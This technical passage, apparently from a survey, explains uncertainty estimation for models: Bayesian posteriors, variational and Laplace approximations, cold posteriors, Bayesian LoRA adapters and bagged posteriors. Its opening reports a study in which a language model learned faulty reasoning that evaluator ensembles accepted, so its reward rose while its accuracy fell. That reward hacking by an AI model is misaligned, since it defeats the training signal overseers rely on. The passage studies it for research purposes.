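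Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as checked answers or new human judgments.

Searching through more candidates makes the problem worse because errors are more likely to determine which answer is chosen. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, and apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ bounds the variance of the ensemble's average error and $K$ is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates, the limit is about $2.9\sqrt{v}$. Enlarging the ensemble lowers $v$, but not below the variance of the error its members share.

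Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of independently trained reward models grows, a language model trained optimally on their average score approaches the model that training on the reward models' long-run average would produce. Adding more reward models does not remove any bias in that long-run average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same failure with an ensemble of evaluator models. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using a reward based on the evaluators' judgments instead of the correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

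## Bayesian posteriors over parameters

Refitting measures how much a model changes when its training data or random seed changes. A Bayesian posterior instead holds the data fixed and combines it with a prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior $p(\theta)$ by the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$, the probability of the observed outcomes under the parameters $\theta$, and divides the result by

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

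This integral makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

### A prior for the five-point slope

If we measure the input from its mean of 3, the line becomes $y = a + b(x-3)$, and we can work out the slope $b$ separately from the height $a$. Fix the noise variance at 0.633. As a function of $b$, the likelihood is then a normal curve centred on the least-squares slope of 0.9, with variance $0.633/10$. Multiplying it by a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$ gives another normal curve. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is their weighted average:

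$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{10}{0.633} + \frac{1}{\tau^2}, \qquad m = s^2\cdot\frac{10}{0.633}\cdot 0.9.$$

With a standard normal prior, $\tau = 1$ and the posterior precision is $15.8 + 1 = 16.8$. The posterior mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.24.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.41 to 1.39 |
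| 1 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.37 to 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.30 |

The flat-prior interval is narrower than the earlier interval of 0.10 to 1.70 because we now treat the noise variance as known. A tighter prior pulls the slope towards zero and narrows the interval. The interval in the last row is the narrowest, but it lies far below the best-fitting slope. A narrow posterior can therefore come from a tight prior as well as from informative data. With a hundred times as many points at the same inputs and with the same scatter, even the last row's prior would give a posterior mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

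People who know a subject can argue about a sensible prior for a slope. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a similar case, a Covid-19 simulation with 940 parameters. Because the parameters stood for things like the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, researchers could give the uncertain ones a range of plausible values. Nobody can judge a single weight in a neural network this way, so the usual default is an independent normal prior for every weight, with mean 0 and the same variance.

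### Sampling the posterior of a network

Algebra solves the integral in Bayes' rule for the line, but not for a neural network. Computing the network's integral by brute force is also impractical. For a small network with 2,701 weights, trying every combination of ten values per weight would take $10^{2701}$ evaluations of the loss. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because the loss has many minima. Researchers therefore either sample from the posterior without computing the integral or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution.

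Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior using only the likelihood times the prior, which is easy to compute for any single setting of the weights. The simplest version proposes a random change to the current setting and divides the new product by the old one. The integral that normalizes the posterior cancels in this ratio. If the ratio is above 1, the algorithm accepts the change, and otherwise it accepts with probability equal to the ratio. For the five-point slope under the standard normal prior, it accepts a move from 0.85 to 1.10 with probability 0.58 and a move from 0.85 to 1.35 with probability 0.12. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

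The result is a list of parameter settings, and running the network with each one gives a spread of predictions. But the settings are guaranteed to be samples from the posterior only for very long runs, and each step of the standard algorithm uses the whole training set. Versions that use a random batch at each step are faster but sample from the posterior only approximately. A chain can also stay near one minimum. In Rügamer's experiments, the chains rarely switched between orderings of the neurons, which did no harm because all the orderings give the same predictions. But a chain could also miss a minimum that gives different predictions.

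### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of training. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and an optimiser looks for the member $q$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is higher when the weights fit the data better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. Maximising the first term minus the second also minimises the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. The output is a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, twice as many numbers as in an ordinary network. Treating the weights as independent, known as the mean-field assumption, ignores all correlations between them.

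If we measure $x$ from zero again in the five-point line example, the intercept and slope have a strong negative correlation. Under a flat prior, the best independent normals have variances $0.633/5$ and $0.633/55$, the reciprocals of the precision matrix's diagonal entries.

| | Exact posterior | Independent normals |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the intercept | 0.697 | 0.127 |
| Variance of the slope | 0.063 | 0.012 |
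| Standard deviation of the line at $x=3$ | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of the line at $x=20$ | 4.29 | 2.18 |

The approximation makes both parameters look far too certain. Its predictions are too uncertain in the middle of the data and too certain far from it. For a line, centring $x$ fixes the problem by removing the correlation, but networks have no similarly simple fix.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this pattern is general in linear regression with the default prior. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is never lower than the exact one. (With a flat prior, as in the table, the two averages are equal.)

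The error can become extreme when there are many parameters. Suppose the data varies along only one direction, spread evenly over $P$ weights, and has reduced the variance there from a prior value of 1 to 0.01. The mean-field variance is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{P-1}{P}\cdot 1\right)^{-1},$$

which is 0.02 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024. In the second case the approximation has thrown away almost everything the data taught it. Odgers and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks fitted to a sine curve. Widening the layers from 16 to 512 neurons made the intervals substantially wider in the region where there was data.

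### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Let $\ell(\theta) = -\log\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise it. The first derivatives are zero at the minimum, so a second-order expansion gives

$$\ell(\theta) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad A = H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I,$$

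where $H$ is the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of a normal prior. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\ell(\theta)}$. Substituting the expansion gives

$$p(\theta\mid D) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big[-\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\Big],$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. For the five-point slope, $A$ is 16.8, and the answer is exact because $\ell$ really is a parabola. The prior's contribution to $A$ works like the damping in influence functions, since it keeps the variance finite in directions without curvature.

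The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss there to set its spread. It leaves out other minima and any departure of the loss from a quadratic. The full Hessian is also too big to use directly for large networks, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. In practice, people use the Gauss–Newton matrix and simplify it further, for example by keeping only its diagonal, the last layer or a small set of directions.

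Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, derive the set of directions that best reproduces the predictive covariance of the full Laplace approximation. In their experiments, the match could be close even when the number of directions was less than 1% of the number of parameters. The exact formula requires quantities that usually can't be computed for large networks, so they also provide an approximate version.

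If we draw weights from the normal distribution and average the resulting predictions, the average can fit the training data worse than the original network does, because some draws land where the parabola no longer describes the loss. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) traces this to the simplified covariances. When outcomes have little noise, the true posterior stays close to the surface of weights that give the same training predictions, but a normal distribution with a simplified covariance spreads away from that surface.

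One remedy is the linearised Laplace approximation, which uses the delta method and so leaves the mean prediction unchanged. Miani and colleagues instead restrict the posterior to parameter directions that, to first order, don't change any training prediction. Their method gives zero variance on the training examples and, under some technical conditions, positive variance elsewhere. They ran it on an image transformer with 28 million parameters.

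### Dropout at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random neurons after training, runs the same input many times, and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. This can be interpreted as variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which each group of weights either keeps its learned values or is set to zero. The method requires only a network trained with dropout and some extra forward passes.

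Suppose training on the centred five-point line drops the slope 10% of the time. Each pass through the trained model then uses a slope of 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.27, close to the exact value of 0.24, but with 500 points it would still be 0.27, while the exact value would be about 0.025. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, so it measures parametric uncertainty only if someone has tuned the rate for that purpose.

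### A Laplace approximation with a handful of directions

In October 2026, Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, and Peter Coveney of University College London proposed a much smaller Laplace approximation. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start from the distribution

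$$\pi_\beta(\theta) \propto \exp\big[-\beta\,L_N(\theta)\big]\,p(\theta),$$

where $L_N$ is the average loss over $N$ training examples and $\beta$ sets how much the loss counts against the prior. If $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the average loss along the $j$-th eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Laplace approximation gives that direction a variance of

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

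The method keeps the $d$ directions with the highest curvature. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative procedure, finds them without building the matrix. The method then draws a random shift along each direction, leaves the weights unchanged in all other directions, and runs the shifted networks to get a spread of predictions. The prior variance is the value that makes the trained weights' component in the kept directions most plausible. To choose $d$, Edeling and Coveney add directions one at a time until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of the outcomes in a held-out calibration set.

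They compare two values of $\beta$. When the loss is half the squared difference and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, ordinary Bayes' rule requires $\beta = N/\sigma^2$, because the log-likelihood is a sum over examples. Their alternative, the mean-loss scaling, uses $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$, which gives the whole data set the weight of one average example. For classification, the two values are $N$ and 1.

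For the five-point slope, $\lambda$ is $10/5 = 2$. With a prior variance of 1, the standard scaling gives a standard deviation of 0.24, and the mean-loss scaling gives 0.49. With 500 points at the same inputs, the standard scaling gives 0.025, while the mean-loss scaling still gives 0.49.

The first test was a toy regression in which a network with 2,701 weights was fitted to a sum of two sine waves plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second used a network with about a million weights to predict the compressive strength of concrete from eight inputs, with data on 1,030 mixtures.

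| Problem | Directions needed, mean-loss scaling | Directions needed, standard scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Toy regression, 50 examples | 2 | 31 |
| Toy regression, 1,000 examples | 2 | 43 |
| Concrete strength | 3 | more than 50 (coverage about 60% at 50) |

Under the standard scaling, the high-curvature directions have almost no variance, so the search has to continue to directions with lower curvature and much larger variance. In the toy problem with 1,000 examples, shifts along these low-curvature directions spoiled both the average prediction and the intervals. Linearising the network repaired the average but left the intervals too narrow. With 50 directions, nominal 95% intervals covered about 75% of the outcomes for 100 training examples and about 40% for 1,000.

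The third test used REINVENT, a small language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. It has about 1.6 million weights and was trained on 1.25 million molecules, or 58.7 million tokens. To save time, Edeling and Coveney computed the curvature from 2,000 molecules. They generated 10,000 strings in each setting and counted the chemically valid ones. The unperturbed model produced 8,692 valid strings.

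| Directions | Valid strings, standard scaling | Valid strings, mean-loss scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
| 2 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

The differences under the standard scaling are no larger than chance would produce. Under the mean-loss scaling with three directions, the model also generated much longer strings, and some of the valid molecules were chemically implausible. Edeling and Coveney describe this test as a sensitivity study. They did not expect it to improve the predictions, since the model's single-token probabilities were already reasonably accurate.

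### Parameter uncertainty or fitted error bars?

The mean-loss intervals probably don't measure parametric uncertainty, in large part because of how Edeling and Coveney choose $d$. Their intervals reflect only the spread caused by the weights, but the calibration outcomes also contain noise. Faller and Martin instead add the noise variance to the prediction before comparing it with outcomes.

In the five-point line example, a correct 90% interval for the height of the line at $x = 3$ would contain a new outcome about 50% of the time. With 500 training points, the correct interval would contain one about 6% of the time, because more data narrows the interval but does not reduce the scatter of the outcomes. A correct posterior therefore fails this coverage test by a wider margin as the data grows, as in the linearised toy results. Weights pass the test only if their spread is wide enough to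 substitute for the noise, and the mean-loss scaling keeps enough spread in the leading directions to do that.

The molecular results are further evidence. Typical draws from a posterior should fit the training data nearly as well as the trained model does. All the training strings were real molecules, so weights that produce invalid strings more than half the time fit the 58.7 million training tokens poorly. Edeling and Coveney conclude that the third direction pushes the model out of its chemically meaningful region, but they regard one or two directions as adding useful variation. Even with one direction, the share of invalid strings rose from 13% to 31%.

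The choice of directions is a separate problem, because the method keeps the high-curvature directions, which the data determines best, and freezes the others, where most of the parametric uncertainty lies. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and each has a sum of squared deviations of 10, with a standard normal prior on both coefficients and the same noise variance as before. When one input is a unit above its mean and the other a unit below, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 1.73. If we keep only the direction with the highest curvature, in which both coefficients rise together, the variance is zero.

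Other low-rank methods avoid this. *Predictive Digital Twins with Quantified Uncertainty for Patient-Specific Decision Making in Oncology* (2025), which fits a tumour model to individual patients, treats the low-rank part as a correction to the prior. With the default prior, the two covariance matrices are

$$\underbrace{\sigma_0^2 I - \sum_{j\le d}(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_j^2)\,p_jp_j^\top}_{\text{correction to the prior}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{j\le d}\sigma_j^2\,p_jp_j^\top}_{\text{Edeling and Coveney}},$$

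where $p_j$ is the $j$-th direction. The first keeps the full prior variance wherever the data had nothing to say. Miani and colleagues go to the opposite extreme from Edeling and Coveney and keep only directions that the training data leaves undetermined.

Edeling and Coveney justify their choices by noting that the flat directions, though individually harmless, are so numerous that sampling all of them makes the intervals far too wide. This is a difficulty for nonlinear networks, but linearising the network reduces it without treating those directions as certain. They also cite evidence that training moves the weights mostly within the high-curvature directions, and argue that uncertainty estimates should focus there. The evidence seems to support the opposite conclusion, since training moves the weights along those directions because the data constrain them.

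The case for the mean-loss scaling is that networks train on an average loss, and that generalised Bayes allows a loss to replace the likelihood. But minimising a sum and minimising an average give the same weights, so the training method does not determine how wide the posterior should be. The mean-loss posterior also depends on how the data is split across updates. Two successive updates on 50 examples each would count every example twice as heavily as one update on all 100.

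Edeling and Coveney accept that a posterior should normally contract as data accumulates, and say that the two scalings define different posteriors. On that reading, the mean-loss version is a way of producing error bars and should be judged by whether they work. They may well work for concrete mixtures like those in the calibration set. However, the same 103 or so mixtures were used both to set the number of directions and to calculate the reported coverage, so there is still no independent check. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method detects false statements by a chatbot.

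Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, study posteriors that raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem still holds if $\alpha$ shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. If $\alpha$ shrinks at the rate $1/n$, which is the mean-loss scaling, the posterior never concentrates and the theorem fails.

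Ray and colleagues also found a case where tuning $\alpha$ on data produces this scaling. They simulated a regression that left out an important predictor and chose $\alpha$ by how well the model predicted held-out examples. The chosen value fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/n$. Their model assumed a noise variance of 1, but the missing predictor had doubled the real scatter, so a wide posterior probably made up for the missing noise, the same substitution as in Edeling and Coveney's intervals. The pattern did not appear in the wages of 28,155 American men, where the same kind of tuning mostly gave large values of $\alpha$.

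### Cold posteriors and the prior

In most experiments, Bayesian neural networks have predicted better with a sharper posterior than with a flatter one. A cold posterior is the whole posterior raised to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. For the five-point slope, $T = 0.25$ keeps the mean at 0.85 and halves the standard deviation to 0.12. Tempering, a related adjustment, applies the power only to the likelihood, which would also move the mean to 0.89. If the model, the prior and the calculation were all correct, $T = 1$ should predict best on average. Researchers disagree about why lower temperatures often give better predictions.

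The prior is one possible cause of the effect. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution reduced it in some experiments. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also did better in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and attributes this to the prior.

Others suspect the likelihood, because image data sets usually contain only pictures whose labels people agreed on, so the outcomes have less noise than a standard classifier assumes. Many training methods also use altered copies of each image, which distorts the count of independent examples. Izmailov and co-authors found that the cold posterior effect came largely from these copies, but later work found that it could persist even with a proper Bayesian treatment of them. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024)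 argues that the effect implies both a misspecified model and underfitting.

Odgers and colleagues show that an approximate posterior can produce the effect even when the model and prior are correct. In the earlier example with 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance on familiar inputs was 0.91, while the exact value was 0.01. A temperature of 0.011 corrects this, but it also cuts the variance to 0.01 in the other 1,023 directions, where the data contains no information and the variance should be 1. In their tests on real regression data, the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. A temperature tuned on familiar data may therefore understate the uncertainty that users need to see on unfamiliar inputs.

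Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the suspects directly on three image data sets. They combined seven approximation methods with four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, without altered copies of the images. The shape of the prior made little difference. The method made a large one:

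- The two mean-field methods improved markedly when cooled, yet were still the least accurate even at their best temperatures.
- The Laplace approximation gave mixed results that depended on the measure.
- Ensembles whose members push one another apart changed little with temperature, and often matched or beat ordinary training.

This is good evidence that the approximation causes much of the effect in practice. It does not rule out the prior as a cause, because Cheng and colleagues changed only the prior's shape and kept its other settings fixed. In the five-point example, the prior's width determined the result. Cheng and colleagues also tuned each method for accuracy, which may not have produced the best uncertainty estimates.

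McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that tempering hardly affects predictions once there is a moderate amount of data. The proof covers misspecified models, but it requires the posterior to concentrate around one best setting of the parameters. They note that Bayesian neural networks never meet the proof's assumptions. The mean-loss scaling also falls outside the theorem, which requires the likelihood's total weight to keep growing with the data.

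### Low-rank weights and language-model adapters

Reducing the number of uncertain parameters also makes a posterior easier to compute. Touré and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product $W = AB^\top$ of two thin matrices and apply mean-field variational inference to $A$ and $B$. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights, but two factors with 16 columns each have only 16,384 entries in total. Weights that depend on the same factor entries vary together, so the method recovers some of the correlations that mean-field inference normally discards. However, the factorization restricts $W$ to low-rank matrices.

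They trained such networks from scratch to predict deaths of adults in intensive care and to classify film reviews. They then measured how often the networks' uncertainty was higher for an unfamiliar case (a newborn patient or a news article) than for a familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| | Single network | Mean-field | Low-rank | Five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: spotting newborns | 0.500 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
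| Intensive care: log loss on adults | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Reviews: accuracy | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Reviews: spotting news articles | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| Reviews: trained numbers (millions) | 9.9 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 49.6 |

The low-rank posterior is clearly a better trade-off than the mean-field one, but its probabilities on familiar patients were the worst in the table. Combining five low-rank networks raised the score for detecting news articles to 0.731, higher than the ordinary ensemble's. A single low-rank posterior evidently misses much of the variation between training runs.

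In language models, too, the posterior can be limited to a small set of parameters, because many people already fine-tune these models with small adapters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaRA* (2026) describes several ways to put a posterior on those numbers, including a Laplace approximation after fine-tuning and variational methods that learn means and variances during fine-tuning. Most of these methods fix the rank in advance, but *BaRA*'s own method adjusts the rank to the input.

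In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The method added about 420,000 parameters and required about 1.2 times as much training computation as ordinary LoRA. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell by up to 84%, while accuracy remained competitive. The 84% reduction is the best result across many tests, and the baseline, ordinary LoRA, tends to become overconfident when there is little fine-tuning data.

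In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the amount of random variation in the adapter depend on the input, which improved both accuracy and calibration. When they predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, the method's uncertainty matched the actual errors more closely than the disagreement within an ensemble of LoRA models did. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) saves more computation by treating as uncertain only the choice of which of the adapter's rank-one components to use. It outperforms dropout applied to the same components.

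Better calibration does not establish that these posteriors describe the adapter's weights correctly, since temperature scaling can also improve calibration and uses no posterior. As with the slope $uv$ earlier, different factors $B$ and $A$ can give the same product $BA$, so much of the posterior spread in the factors may have no effect on predictions. An adapter posterior also treats the billions of frozen weights as known exactly, so it does not show how the answers would change if pretraining had gone differently.

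## Where resampling and Bayesian answers differ, and how to test them

For the slope of the five-point line, the pairs bootstrap gives a standard deviation of 0.33. The posterior gives 0.25 with a flat prior and 0.09 with the tightest prior in the earlier table. More data brings these figures closer together if the model is correct, but the bootstrap and the posterior can differ with any amount of data if the model is wrong.

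### Why the answers agree in large samples

According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the number of observations $n$ grows. The classical version has these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from the model at some true setting $\theta_0$, which does not lie on the edge of the allowed range.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near $\theta_0$, and the Fisher information $J$, its average curvature per observation, is an invertible matrix.
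- Enough data can tell $\theta_0$ apart from any setting that is not close to it.
- The number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around $\theta_0$.

Then, with $\hat\theta$ as the maximum-likelihood estimate,

$$\sup_A\Big|\,P(\theta\in A\mid D) - N\big(A;\ \hat\theta,\ J^{-1}/n\big)\Big| \;\longrightarrow\; 0 .$$

The expression compares the probabilities that the posterior and the normal distribution give to a set $A$ of parameter values. The difference vanishes even for the set where they differ most.

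With a lot of data, the log-likelihood near its peak is almost exactly a parabola with curvature $nJ$, which gives a normal posterior with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. The prior hardly varies over the narrow range around the peak, so it has almost no effect on the posterior.

Refitting the model to a bootstrap sample moves the peak. In large samples, the refits have covariance $J^{-1}KJ^{-1}/n$, the sandwich formula again, where $K$ is the variance of the gradient across examples. Fits to new data sets from the same source would have the same covariance.

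The posterior's width therefore depends only on the curvature, while the bootstrap also responds to how much the gradients actually vary. For a correct model $K = J$, and the two covariances coincide. To see why with one parameter, let $g_\theta$ be the derivative of $\log p_\theta$. Its average under the model is zero at every $\theta$, and differentiating that statement gives

$$\int p_\theta\, g_\theta\,dy = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \int p_\theta\, g_\theta'\,dy + \int p_\theta\, g_\theta^2\,dy = -J + K = 0 .$$

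The averages here use the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$. If the data comes from another distribution, $K$ and $J$ need not be equal.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* uses a logistic regression with one input to illustrate the agreement. Jain and Bates drew 100 curves from the posterior and fitted another 100 to bootstrap samples. The two sets looked very similar, and the mutual information calculated from each was nearly the same.

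Neural networks break several of the conditions. Their Fisher information is singular, and people usually enlarge a network when they have more data.

### A mean with the wrong noise

Suppose we estimate a mean from 100 observations and assume that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 3. With a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, but the average actually varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$. The 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the average, which is about two thirds of 0.3, so it covers the true mean only 49% of the time.

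In the notation above, $J = 1$ and $K = 9$. With 10,000 observations, both spreads would be ten times smaller, but the coverage would still be 49%. The bootstrap resamples the observations, so it reflects their real scatter and gives a spread of about 0.3.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, credits Kleijn and van der Vaart with the first general version of the theorem for wrong models. The posterior still becomes normal with covariance $J^{-1}/n$, but it centres on the parameter setting that brings the model closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that the posterior's intervals can be too wide as well as too narrow. If we assumed a noise standard deviation of 3 when it was really 1, the interval would be three times as wide as necessary and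 would almost always cover the mean.

In this example the closest setting is the true mean. For a straight line fitted to a curve, the closest setting is only the best available line, and the bootstrap measures variation around that line, not the line's distance from the curve.

### Averaging posteriors over bootstrap samples

Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, combine the two approaches. They draw $M$ observations with replacement from the original $N$, compute the posterior for this new data set, and repeat the procedure 50 or 100 times. The bagged posterior is the average of these distributions. By the law of total variance, its variance is

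$$\underbrace{\text{average posterior variance}}_{\text{Bayesian}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{variance of the posterior means}}_{\text{bootstrap}} .$$

For the mean of 100 observations with a real noise of 3, the results are:

| Method | Spread, noise assumed 1 | Coverage | Spread, noise assumed 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.10 | 49% | 0.30 | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 0.30 | 95% | 0.30 | 95% |
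| Bagged posterior, $M=100$ | 0.32 | 96% | 0.42 | 99% |
| Bagged posterior, $M=200$ | 0.22 | 86% | 0.30 | 95% |

Setting $M = N$ protects against wrong assumptions about the noise, but it makes the interval about 40% too wide when the model is correct. Setting $M = 2N$ gives the right width for a correct model but less protection if the model is wrong. Huggins and Miller recommend $M = N$ as slightly conservative and prove that it is never overconfident in large samples.

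They also propose a test that does not require a true parameter. If two teams collect independent data from the same source and each computes a valid 95% interval, both intervals contain the target with probability at least $0.95^2$, so they overlap at least 90% of the time. In the example, the posteriors' intervals overlap only 64% of the time, while the bagged ones with $M = 100$ overlap more than 99%. Passing the test does not prove that the intervals are valid, since a team that always reported the same interval would also pass.

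Huggins and Miller applied the method to crime counts from 1,994 American communities, using a Poisson regression on 100 characteristics of each community. They repeatedly split the data into two halves and compared the intervals each half produced for held-out communities. The ordinary posterior fell short of the required overlap in the vast majority of splits, while the bagged posterior never did. The bagged model also gave the held-out counts a probability about 2.9 times as high as the ordinary model did, on geometric average. Bagging changed some conclusions as well. For example, the ordinary posterior placed the coefficient for upper-quartile rent clearly below zero, while the bagged posterior peaked sharply at zero.

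In simulations, bagging slightly worsened predictions when the model was correct but could greatly improve them when the model was wrong. Bagging requires 50 or more posterior calculations, which can run in parallel. *Variational bagging* (2025) applies the same averaging to variational posteriors.

A Bayesian can object to averaging over resampled data sets at all. The user's guide for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, describes the method in *Bayesian bootstrap and bagging* as "not a pure Bayesian approach to updating". Huggins and Miller justify it with Jeffrey conditionalisation, a rule for updating on a probability distribution over possible evidence instead of on known evidence. But the researcher knows which data set was observed, so an orthodox Bayesian sees no reason to average over others.

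The more practical reply is to fix the model. In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman says he has no plans to use standard errors corrected by the sandwich formula and prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly. This works in the example, because treating the noise as an unknown parameter brings the posterior's standard deviation to about 0.3.

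Estimating a single noise level can make intervals too narrow when the noise varies with the input. Suppose we observe many outcomes at each of the inputs 1 to 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 at the two ends and 1 in between. If we fit a line that assumes the same noise variance everywhere, the 95% interval for the slope covers the true value only 86% of the time. A Bayesian who suspects this pattern can let the noise vary with $x$. With a large network, people rarely know which assumption has failed, but they can use bagging without knowing.

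Correcting the width does not correct the centre, however. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (Freedman, 2012) notes that when a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, and the correction hardly helps. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, treat a divergence between the ordinary and corrected errors as a warning, because it takes considerable optimism to assume that nothing else in the model is wrong. *Using bagged posteriors for robust inference and model criticism* (2019) develops a similar check from the bagged posterior. With $M = N$ and a correct model, the bagged posterior's variance should be about twice that of the ordinary posterior, but in the example it is ten times as large.

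### Testing an uncertainty that nobody observes

Users can't check estimates of parametric uncertainty against a record of outcomes, because they never see the true parameters and usually have only one training set. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can count how often it rained on the days given a 70% chance of rain.

Simulation supplies both. A researcher chooses a true relationship, generates many data sets from it, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the truth. With 1,000 data sets, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The estimate applies only to data like the simulated data. In the example, a researcher who simulated a noise of 1 would find that the posterior interval covers the mean 95% of the time, and would not discover that its coverage on real data is 49%.

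Coverage of held-out outcomes can be measured on real data, but it depends on the noise as well as on parametric uncertainty. Suppose we know the noise is 3, estimate the mean from 100 observations, and ignore the uncertainty in that mean. Our 95% intervals for a new observation would cover it 94.9% of the time. Detecting that shortfall would take nearly 150,000 new observations, each with its own training set. A method can therefore pass this test with no parametric uncertainty. It can also pass by using parametric uncertainty to make up for missing noise, as the mean-loss intervals of Edeling and Coveney showed.

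Another common test is whether a method gives unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The usual score depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves it unchanged. A program that measured each input's distance from the training data could score well without using the model's parameters. Correct uncertainty can also fail the test. If the outcome doesn't depend on $x$, it is correct to predict the average everywhere and to give $x = 3$ and $x = 20$ the same standard error.

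Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) raise related objections in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. A method's score on tests with unfamiliar inputs depends on which shift the tester chooses. Another popular test, in which the model declines to answer the hardest cases, rewards good estimates of total uncertainty, whether or not the method separates noise from lack of knowledge.

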